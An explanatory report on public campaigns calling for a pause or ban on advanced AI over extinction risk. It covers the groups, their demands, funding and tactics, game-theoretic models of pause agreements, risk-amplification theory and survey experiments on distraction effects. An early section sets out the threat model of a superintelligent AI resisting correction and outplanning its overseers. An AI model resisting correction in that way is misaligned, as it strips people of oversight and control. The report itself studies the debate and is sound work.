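# Public campaigns for collective action on AI existential risk and their effect on the debate

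## What the campaigns are and what they ask for

A loose movement of nonprofits, scientists and volunteers is asking governments and companies to slow, limit or forbid the development of the most advanced AI. Its members hold that such AI poses an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued this for years, mostly to specialists. The public campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. By the autumn of 2026, a nurses' union and several climate groups had joined a call to "freeze" AI.

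Engineers train an AI model on very large amounts of data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the result. They cannot yet reliably predict from its inner workings how it will act in a new situation. Campaigners fear that this process will produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. If such a system's aims differed from those its makers intended, it might resist correction, and it would plan and persuade better than the people trying to correct it. Some campaigners also fear that people will gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Many experts reject the argument. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. But some people who build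 AI share the worry, and campaigners constantly quote them. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page recruiting for a protest, carries a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

A company that believes all this still has a reason to carry on. If it stops alone, its rivals continue, the danger hardly shrinks, and the company loses its customers and its influence over what happens next. Rival governments face the same choice. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by holding back together but each would lose by holding back alone. The protest group PauseAI (2024) draws the usual conclusion that the halt has to be global, because nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others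 keep theirs.

### The groups

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, including the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The institute makes grants, lobbies, and gathers signatures from well-known people. Its demands have become stricter. In 2023 it called for a six-month halt, and in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded in San Francisco in 2022, does research and lobbying. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called extinction risk from AI a global priority. The statement proposed no measures, which may be why the heads of leading AI companies were willing to sign it.

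The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the oldest of the groups. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it did technical research on making AI safe. Its leaders no longer expect that research to succeed in time and now argue for stopping AI development. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

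PauseAI is a volunteer movement. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht in May 2023. It has since grown into a federation of more than fifteen national groups under a new chief executive, Maxime Fournes. PauseAI US is a separate organisation run by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. PauseAI's staff concede that the shared name confuses people. PauseAI US divides its work between building local groups and lobbying lawmakers.

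Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over methods. PauseAI's account, which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes, is that its leaders would not let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter carry out illegal direct actions, so the two founded their own group in 2024. Stop AI has since heckled speakers from the AI safety world as well as blockading companies. (Transformer is a newsletter with ties of its own: the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, as its guide discloses.)

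ControlAI briefs lawmakers and buys advertising, but holds no demonstrations. It began in London in October 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and two colleagues, Amadori and Alfour, set out its strategy in a long appeal to donors, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They describe the organisation as an attempt to replace "artisanal" advocacy with something closer to a sales funnel. Each campaign is measured by a number, such as how many lawmakers have signed a statement, and a recent graduate can be given the job of increasing it.

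Stop the AI Race organises marches with a single request, a deal between the United States and China. It called marches in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris for 14 November 2026, the last together with PauseAI's French chapter. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* explains that Donald Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in China, and the marchers wanted the two to agree to end the AI arms race. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the Paris route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

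Irreplaceable is the newest campaign and has the broadest membership. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its "Freeze AI" coalition includes National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Women's March. It also includes two organisations that campaign mainly on extinction or loss of control: Stop the AI Race and Evitable, a group founded by the Montreal AI professor David Krueger. Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Only the slowdown concerns existential risk, while the other two are about who decides how AI gets used and who profits from it.

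### The demands

In this report, a pause means a temporary halt to training more powerful general AI systems. A superintelligence ban means a prohibition on building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Campaigns also make several weaker demands and one stronger one.

| Demand | What it would mean | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Companies test models before release and answer in law for the harm they do | ControlAI's British statement; the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also asks for a ban |
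| Red lines | Governments forbid particular abilities or uses of AI and permit the rest | PauseAI's German chapter |
| Conditional pause | Development continues under audit until inspectors find the risk unacceptable | *International Agreements on AI Safety* |
| Treaty with an inspection agency | Training above a limit stops worldwide until developers can show it is safe | PauseAI |
| Superintelligence ban | Nobody builds superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents | Future of Life Institute; ControlAI and MIRI also seek a ban |
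| Permanent stop | Nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) at all | Stop AI |

A conditional pause and PauseAI's treaty both involve inspectors and limits on computing power, but they differ in whether companies may train very large models by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews earlier treaty ideas and proposes its own, would allow such training as long as companies submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could then order a halt. PauseAI's proposal would ban training any general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, unless its safety is guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic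 operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and releases. To detect violations, governments would track specialised chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers.

PauseAI wrote that version in October 2024, and AI companies have long since passed the limit it sets. Read literally, it would now forbid training models much weaker than ones already on sale. PauseAI also foresees a problem with any fixed limit, because training gets cheaper every year and a few thousand dollars of hardware might one day be enough for a dangerous system. It therefore suggests considering restrictions on publishing training methods and improving chips. It adds that there may be no way to keep AI under control,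 in which case the training should never resume. The demand for a temporary halt at a handful of companies could thus lead to permanent controls on research and hardware.

A superintelligence ban is weaker than a pause in some respects. It forbids something that does not yet exist, and it lets companies keep improving their models up to some point short of it. Nobody has settled where that point lies, which opponents of a ban emphasize. MIRI's researchers try to avoid this problem by proposing to regulate the inputs to AI development. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher concedes that verifying compliance would be hard. MIRI also rejects the milder option of preparing an off-switch now and deciding later whether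 to use it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

A group's goal can differ from what it asks people to sign. ControlAI wants an international ban, but its statement, which more than 110 British lawmakers support, calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security but does not mention a ban, so supporting it does not necessarily mean advocating one.

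The freeze is harder to classify. The October walkout demanded a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails, KQED reported, so the condition for lifting it is political, not scientific. The timetable is slow by the standards of the older groups. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for building a base, 2027 for a shared agenda, 2028 for the elections and 2029 for legislation, with binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030. Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in October 2025 that superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. If he is even roughly right, the rules would take effect too late.

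### The tactics

The open letter remains the cheapest tactic, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have relied on it most. Books and events reach people willing to spend more time on the subject. MIRI has a bestselling book, and PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. ControlAI's leaders admire such efforts but doubt that anyone can repeat them at will, noting that you can't publish a book every week. They prefer paid videos and briefings of lawmakers, because more money buys more of both. By their count, ControlAI has met lawmakers over 300 times, and most of those lawmakers had never heard anyone explain extinction risk before.

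PauseAI, Stop the AI Race and, more recently, Irreplaceable organise marches. PauseAI keeps its marches legal and uses them to show that its cause has public support. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, chiefly by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter also took part in a hunger strike outside AI companies in 2025, a related tactic that broke no law. Litigation is the least developed tactic among the extinction-focused groups. PauseAI US lists "legal strategies" among its aims, and some of PauseAI's volunteer lawyers are exploring a negligence case against governments.

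### The money

The campaigns' budgets differ by orders of magnitude. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles data on such organisations, puts the institute's 2024 spending at $17.4 million and gives a figure of $360,000 for lobbying. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In mid-2026 it told prospective donors that its money would run out in October, that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, and that $1 million a year would let it grow as planned.

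The national pause groups rely on repeated appeals for money. PauseAI US (2024) asked the public for help after it got nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn donates. It then raised $100,000, which it described as more than a third of what it needed for 2025, so its budget for that year was under $300,000. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, according to its director, Joseph Miller. PauseAI's international body had paid all of that, but Miller wrote that it could do so only until mid-2026.

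ControlAI had a team of fewer than 15 in 2025 and wants to work on a larger scale. Miotti and colleagues ask for $50 million a year, including about $16 million for advertising and enough to pay some eighteen people to brief the US Congress. They estimate a roughly 10% chance of winning a ban with that budget and 30% with $500 million, but say these percentages come mostly from gut feeling. The estimates also appear in a request for money, so they are weak evidence of the campaign's chances.

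A few people who made fortunes in technology fund much of the field. One is Tallinn, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records $1 million from him to the centre in 2024. Another is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is the main funder of AI safety work generally, though ControlAI criticises it at length. Both men were also early investors in Anthropic. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump use these investments to accuse the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The investments do not show that the campaigns serve Anthropic, and most of the demands above would stop its main business along with other AI companies'.

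### From elite institutions to the public

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade the same donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that the money trained people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This spending did not create much public concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. PauseAI's leaders came to a similar view through their political work. They recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she needed more public support.

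The groups have responded partly by paying established creators to reach their audiences. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported creators who had become known for romance novels or climate change, on condition that 60% of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society. Experienced organisers from other movements have also joined the campaigns. Humans in Control (HIC), a grassroots group in the freeze coalition, has made Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, its executive director. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public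 engagement, but parted with him after an old remark surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the risk.

As the campaigns have reached a larger audience, their message has also broadened. The Future of Life Institute organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. Ekō, another backer, has a petition called *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) that warns of AI without an off-switch, but the pledge people sign is about dignity, creativity and work, and mentions neither extinction nor a ban. PauseAI has run a campaign on jobs to bring people into the conversation about catastrophe, and Irreplaceable starts with electricity bills, layoffs and children.

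ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in its first year and has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Miotti and colleagues argue that a prohibition would require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and that only people who understand the specific danger will refuse half-measures. They argue that a vague dislike of AI is no substitute for this understanding and may do harm. ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend their time campaigning on job loss or AI ethics.

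## How campaigning is supposed to work, and how it could backfire

ControlAI's narrow message and Irreplaceable's broad one are based on different ideas of how a campaign changes policy. Theory can show what would have to be true for either approach to succeed, but not which idea is right.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose once between Race and Pause without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. In the middle column, nobody expects a catastrophe. The right-hand column subtracts an expected loss, the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability. Each developer loses 5 if only one of them races, no matter which, and 7 if both do.

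| Choices | Payoffs with no danger | Payoffs with expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 5 for the racer, −3 for the other |
| Both race | 7 each | 0 each |

If there is no danger, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival pauses, and 7 instead of 2 if the rival races. When both race, each gets 7, which is more than the 6 each would get if both paused. Once the developers expect a loss from the danger, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival pauses, pausing gives 6 and racing gives 5. If the rival races, racing gives 0 and pausing gives −3. Both pausing and both racing are now stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all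 stay at their posts.

Belief in the danger therefore makes a pause possible but does not guarantee it, because each developer still needs assurance that the other will pause. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 9p − 3 on average and racing 5p, so pausing is the better choice only when p is above 75%. If the losses were one point larger, at 6 and 8, the threshold would be 60%. A campaign could help by raising the perceived danger, or by winning inspections that make a rival's promise easier to believe.

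Convincing only one of the two developers achieves nothing here, because the other will race regardless, and the convinced one, knowing this, is better off racing too. This is a problem for a movement whose groups work mostly in North America and Europe, since developers elsewhere may remain unconvinced.

If the true loss is zero, a joint pause gives each developer 6 instead of the 7 they would get from racing, so a false alarm loses each of them one point. If the loss is as large as feared and both race anyway, each ends up 6 points worse off than under a pause. Suppose the developers think the campaigners' estimate has some chance of being right, and otherwise expect no loss. They prefer a joint pause to a race once that chance passes one in seven. But each is tempted to cheat until the chance passes 80%, when the expected payoff from racing alone falls below 6. Between those figures they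 face a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better under a joint pause than in a race, but each can do better still by racing while the other pauses. The exact percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but the gap between wanting a pause and keeping one also appears in the published models.

### Models of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of this game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute.

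In their model two states choose once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states pay a cost C. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's odds against a paused rival. For evenly matched states, a joint pause is stable when C is at least

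W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × ½ − 1.

The term s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, set at 0.85, and B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. A small σ means that a head start or a sprint nearly decides the contest. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6. Joint racing also stays stable until C reaches about 8.9, according to a companion formula. States are therefore in the same position as the two developers above if they consider losing control between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this region Trust. They call the region below it Preemption, where both states race, and the region above it Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does.

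When one side is ahead, it can accept a pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard may see racing as its only chance. The paper calls this outcome Subversion. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides behave alike, the laggard keeps to a pause only if C is above about 3.6.

The paper lists many of its simplifications: the model has only two states, each moves once, neither can choose anything between racing and pausing, and both put the same value on C. It also treats each government as a single actor, although elections give real leaders shorter-term aims. More importantly for the campaigns, the model assumes that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe, yet one of the states still goes on to build superintelligence and collect the prize. The result therefore fits a pause that ends in safe development better than a ban that might never end.

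In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND found a similar threshold with a simpler model. (Their centre's donors include Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy.) Let A be the payoff for developing artificial general intelligence first, B the payoff for coming second, x the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and c the damage both suffer if either hurries. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, hurrying is always the better choice. When c is larger, joint care is stable, but so is joint haste. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. The careful option is slower development rather than a halt, so the model applies most directly to the conditional pause. Abraham and colleagues add that recognising the danger is not enough unless that recognition is common knowledge, so that each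 government knows the other shares it, and each can verify what the other is doing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of catastrophe above which a joint pause is stable. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. All these writers take the size of the danger as given, but the campaigns' critics dispute it.

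The results differ somewhat when the players can react to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the companies respond only to their current positions, racing is the stable pattern when risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when risk is moderate, and they can't keep racing forever when risk is high. At moderate risk, restraint breaks down if the companies can hide new models from each other for too long.

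Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that an agreement can also break down over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, leaving its rival less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, where the follower starts six months behind, a pause holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and are not forecasts. Still, the mechanism gives PauseAI a reason to want limits on chips as well as on training.

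### How a warning grows or fades

In these models the perceived danger is simply a number, but in public life people hear about dangers from scientists, reporters, campaigners and friends, who alter the message as they pass it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while serious ones such as indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt attract little interest. Borrowing from communications theory, they described information about a hazard as passing through "amplification stations", each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others before sending it on. These stations include activist groups, news media, public agencies and scientists.

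A large volume of information can make a risk seem greater, whether or not the information is accurate. Open disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and if they already fear it, their concern is likely to grow. Dramatic reports and powerful images, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear power, have a similar effect. People then interpret what they hear according to their values and their friends' views. They also consider what an event suggests about future dangers, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many may cause little stir because people understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if it suggests that nobody is in control. Another of their examples is an official resigning on grounds of conscience, which leads the public to think that managers are hiding something.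 By that logic, a safety researcher who quits an AI company in protest might move people more than another open letter.

Public reaction to a danger can have effects far beyond the original event, and can add to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues thought it likely that nobody would die from the radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but the accident brought stricter rules and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Operators also shut plants down and restarted them more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

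Kasperson and colleagues don't use "amplification" to mean exaggeration. They reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, and they think public reactions sometimes correct technical estimates that are too narrow. Anyone who accuses AI campaigners of overstating the danger therefore needs an independent standard of what the evidence supports, which this framework doesn't provide. The framework can also fit almost any outcome after the fact, since it allows a risk signal to either grow or shrink. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test of the framework, used records of 128 hazard events. Amplification did much to shape the events' social and economic effects, but it also varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks, which counts against the idea that campaigners can turn any hazard into a scare.

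### From campaign to policy

Marches and advertising mostly rely on raising the salience of AI risk, meaning how high people rank it against other issues. Salience differs from worry, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and still vote on the cost of housing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue ranks low, elites and institutions decide what happens to it. They expect this to favour the technology industry in the United States. If enough voters rank AI high, politicians face "policy demand" and have a reason to resist the industry's lobbyists.

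Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction can create this demand. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover to relate the warning to, and that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI sounds like fiction. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and their case depends on the resulting pressure producing structural measures against AI risk more generally, as they expect it to. But voters who are angry about chatbots harming children might be content with child-safety rules, which need not restrain the development of superintelligence. In the game, a parent's anger about chatbots does not increase the loss that a government expects from racing, so ControlAI's objection to the broad approach has some force.

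A campaign can also skip the public and persuade elites directly. The moratorium models fit this route best because they depend on what the government itself believes. Kasperson and colleagues argue that a prestigious, independent source gets through filters that stop other messages, and can for a while make up for thin factual content, which helps explain why the campaigns collect eminent signatures. The weakness of this route is that officials rarely decide alone. PauseAI's sympathiser in the European Parliament was already persuaded but was waiting for public pressure.

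A militant group may also help moderate campaigners by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's most extreme wing on support for its moderates the radical flank effect. It can also be negative, when moderates suffer guilt by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and methods varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not. The result for animal rights groups was in the same direction.

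Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, did not increase that support. If this carries over to AI, a blockade by Stop AI might make PauseAI look sensible, but MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt would not by itself make a testing law look moderate. Simpson and colleagues concede that reading about two groups in quick succession encourages people to contrast them. *The Radical Flank* reports less consistent results from two experiments. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates in one and reduced support for the radicals in the other. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI did something similar when it refused to let its members break the law.

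### How it could backfire

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws concern or resources away from immediate harms such as bias and job loss. Kasperson and colleagues' observation that repeated stories direct attention towards one risk and away from competing ones gives this some support. But the hypothesis depends on attention to AI being more or less fixed. Extinction warnings might instead make people more interested in AI's harms generally, and researchers have since run experiments to test which happens.

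Repeated warnings may also tire people. They cannot respond to every risk they hear about, and Kasperson and colleagues regard ignoring some of them as a normal way of coping. When campaigners warn of catastrophe within a few years, each year without one makes the next warning easier to dismiss, even if the danger is real.

Any movement that grows risks polarisation. According to Kasperson and colleagues, once political opponents use a risk against each other, rhetoric escalates and people interpret new evidence according to the side they are on. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, saw signs of such a split in Germany. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups: Fridays for Future, which is moderate, and Last Generation, which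 blocked roads. In the weeks when Last Generation got more coverage, support for Fridays for Future rose in the comments of left-leaning outlets and fell in those of right-leaning ones. An average across all readers could have hidden this split. The pattern did not persist over longer periods.

Warnings may also advertise AI's power, since a general or an investor might want to be the first to own a machine that could overpower humanity. Suppose the campaigns convince both developers in the game that there is a danger, but also that racing alone is worth 12 before losses instead of 10. Racing alone then gives 7 after the loss, which is more than the 6 from pausing together, so the joint pause is no longer stable. Likewise, in the moratorium model, the threshold for a pause rises with W. For evenly matched states, it rises from about 0.8 when W is 0.7 to about 1.6 when W is 1. Roussel and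 colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is feasible encourages racing, but their formulas support this less well. One state always wins in the formulas, so σ represents doubt about who will win, not about whether anyone can.

Finally, the campaigns may help large AI companies win rules that suit them. Audits and licences cost a small company proportionally more than a big one, and a halt would keep the current leaders ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. But a company's motive for supporting restraint is hard to infer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about their own profits can prefer joint restraint because a disaster would put them out of business.

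### What each route predicts

Critics often call a campaign counterproductive without saying what it has damaged. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, distinguish effects on a movement's demand from effects on the movement itself, and effects on public opinion from effects on policy. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for disrupting traffic and sporting events, drew attention to its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences and did not turn the public against climate policy. But newspaper coverage of the group was largely about disorder and crime, and its effect on support for climate activism was less clear. An AI campaign could likewise become unpopular while its cause gains support.

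It is also hard to tell whether a campaign caused the changes predicted below, because better AI models, accidents and layoffs would raise concern without one. Evidence about timing, or a comparison with people the campaign did not reach, is therefore more useful than a rising trend in concern.

| Route | What we should observe if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Voters rank AI higher among national problems, and politicians who need their votes then change position | Worry rises but AI's rank does not, or policy changes first |
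| Persuading elites | Lawmakers whom campaigners have briefed change their votes or bills more than similar colleagues do | They sign statements and then vote as before |
| Positive radical flank effect | Support for moderate groups rises after disruptive protests | No change, or a rise that began before the protests |
| Distraction | Concern about immediate harms, or money for tackling them, falls as extinction warnings spread | Concern about both rises together |
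| Fatigue | Similar warnings get a weaker response each time | The response stays as strong when people hear the warning again |
| Negative radical flank effect | Support for lawful groups falls after blockades or violence by others | Only the radicals lose support |
| Polarisation | The gap between parties widens on whether to limit AI | Support moves in the same direction in all parties |
| Advertising AI's power | People who hear the warnings become keener to invest in AI or to beat rival countries | They become more willing to accept joint limits |
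| Helping incumbents | Leading companies shape the rules, and smaller rivals bear most of the cost | The rules mainly restrict the leading companies, which lobby against them |

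## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to people's worries

If talk of extinction distracts people from other AI risks, those who have just read a warning should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses than similar people who have not. Researchers can test this by randomly dividing participants into groups, showing one group the warning and asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from luck, and news of a layoff or a new AI model affects them all equally. The drawback is that these experiments use a few minutes of reading to represent years of campaigning.

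### Do warnings crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

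Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risk from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After Study 1, the researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was over the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions.

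The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
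| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
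| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The warning slightly raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe, as a campaigner would want. On the five-point scale, the increases were 0.28 and 0.25 points, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. On the ten-point scale, the increase was only about 3% of the length, and the evidence for it is weak after adjustment.

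The adjustment matters a good deal for the distraction hypothesis. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that a test of something with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false alarm, which is tolerable for a single test but not for many. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data, and 27 of these were for Study 2. If the headlines had no effect and the 27 tests were independent, there would still be a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Adjusting the p-values compensates by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The crudest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with 27 tests, 0.002 becomes 0.054. Preregistration stops researchers from running dozens of tests and reporting only the ones that worked, but it does not remove the need for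 this adjustment.

Only one result in the table suggests distraction. In Study 2, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off, but the difference between 0.051 and 0.049 means little. A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not reappear in Study 3, when Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 new people about three weeks later. The published figures for Study 3 are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a slight distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked everyone about every outcome, whereas Study 2 asked each person about one of each kind.

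The other six estimates for immediate harms are all positive, and one of them is the only estimate that clearly survives adjustment. In Study 1, people who read about extinction also came to think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, as one would expect if a warning about AI makes people warier of AI generally. In Study 2, too, the participants who rated immediate harms as less weighty rated them as more likely. Perhaps job losses seem smaller on a ten-point scale to people who have just read about human extinction.

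Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that human extinction would have about as much impact as biased software, so some participants may instead have been rating how seriously they took each topic.

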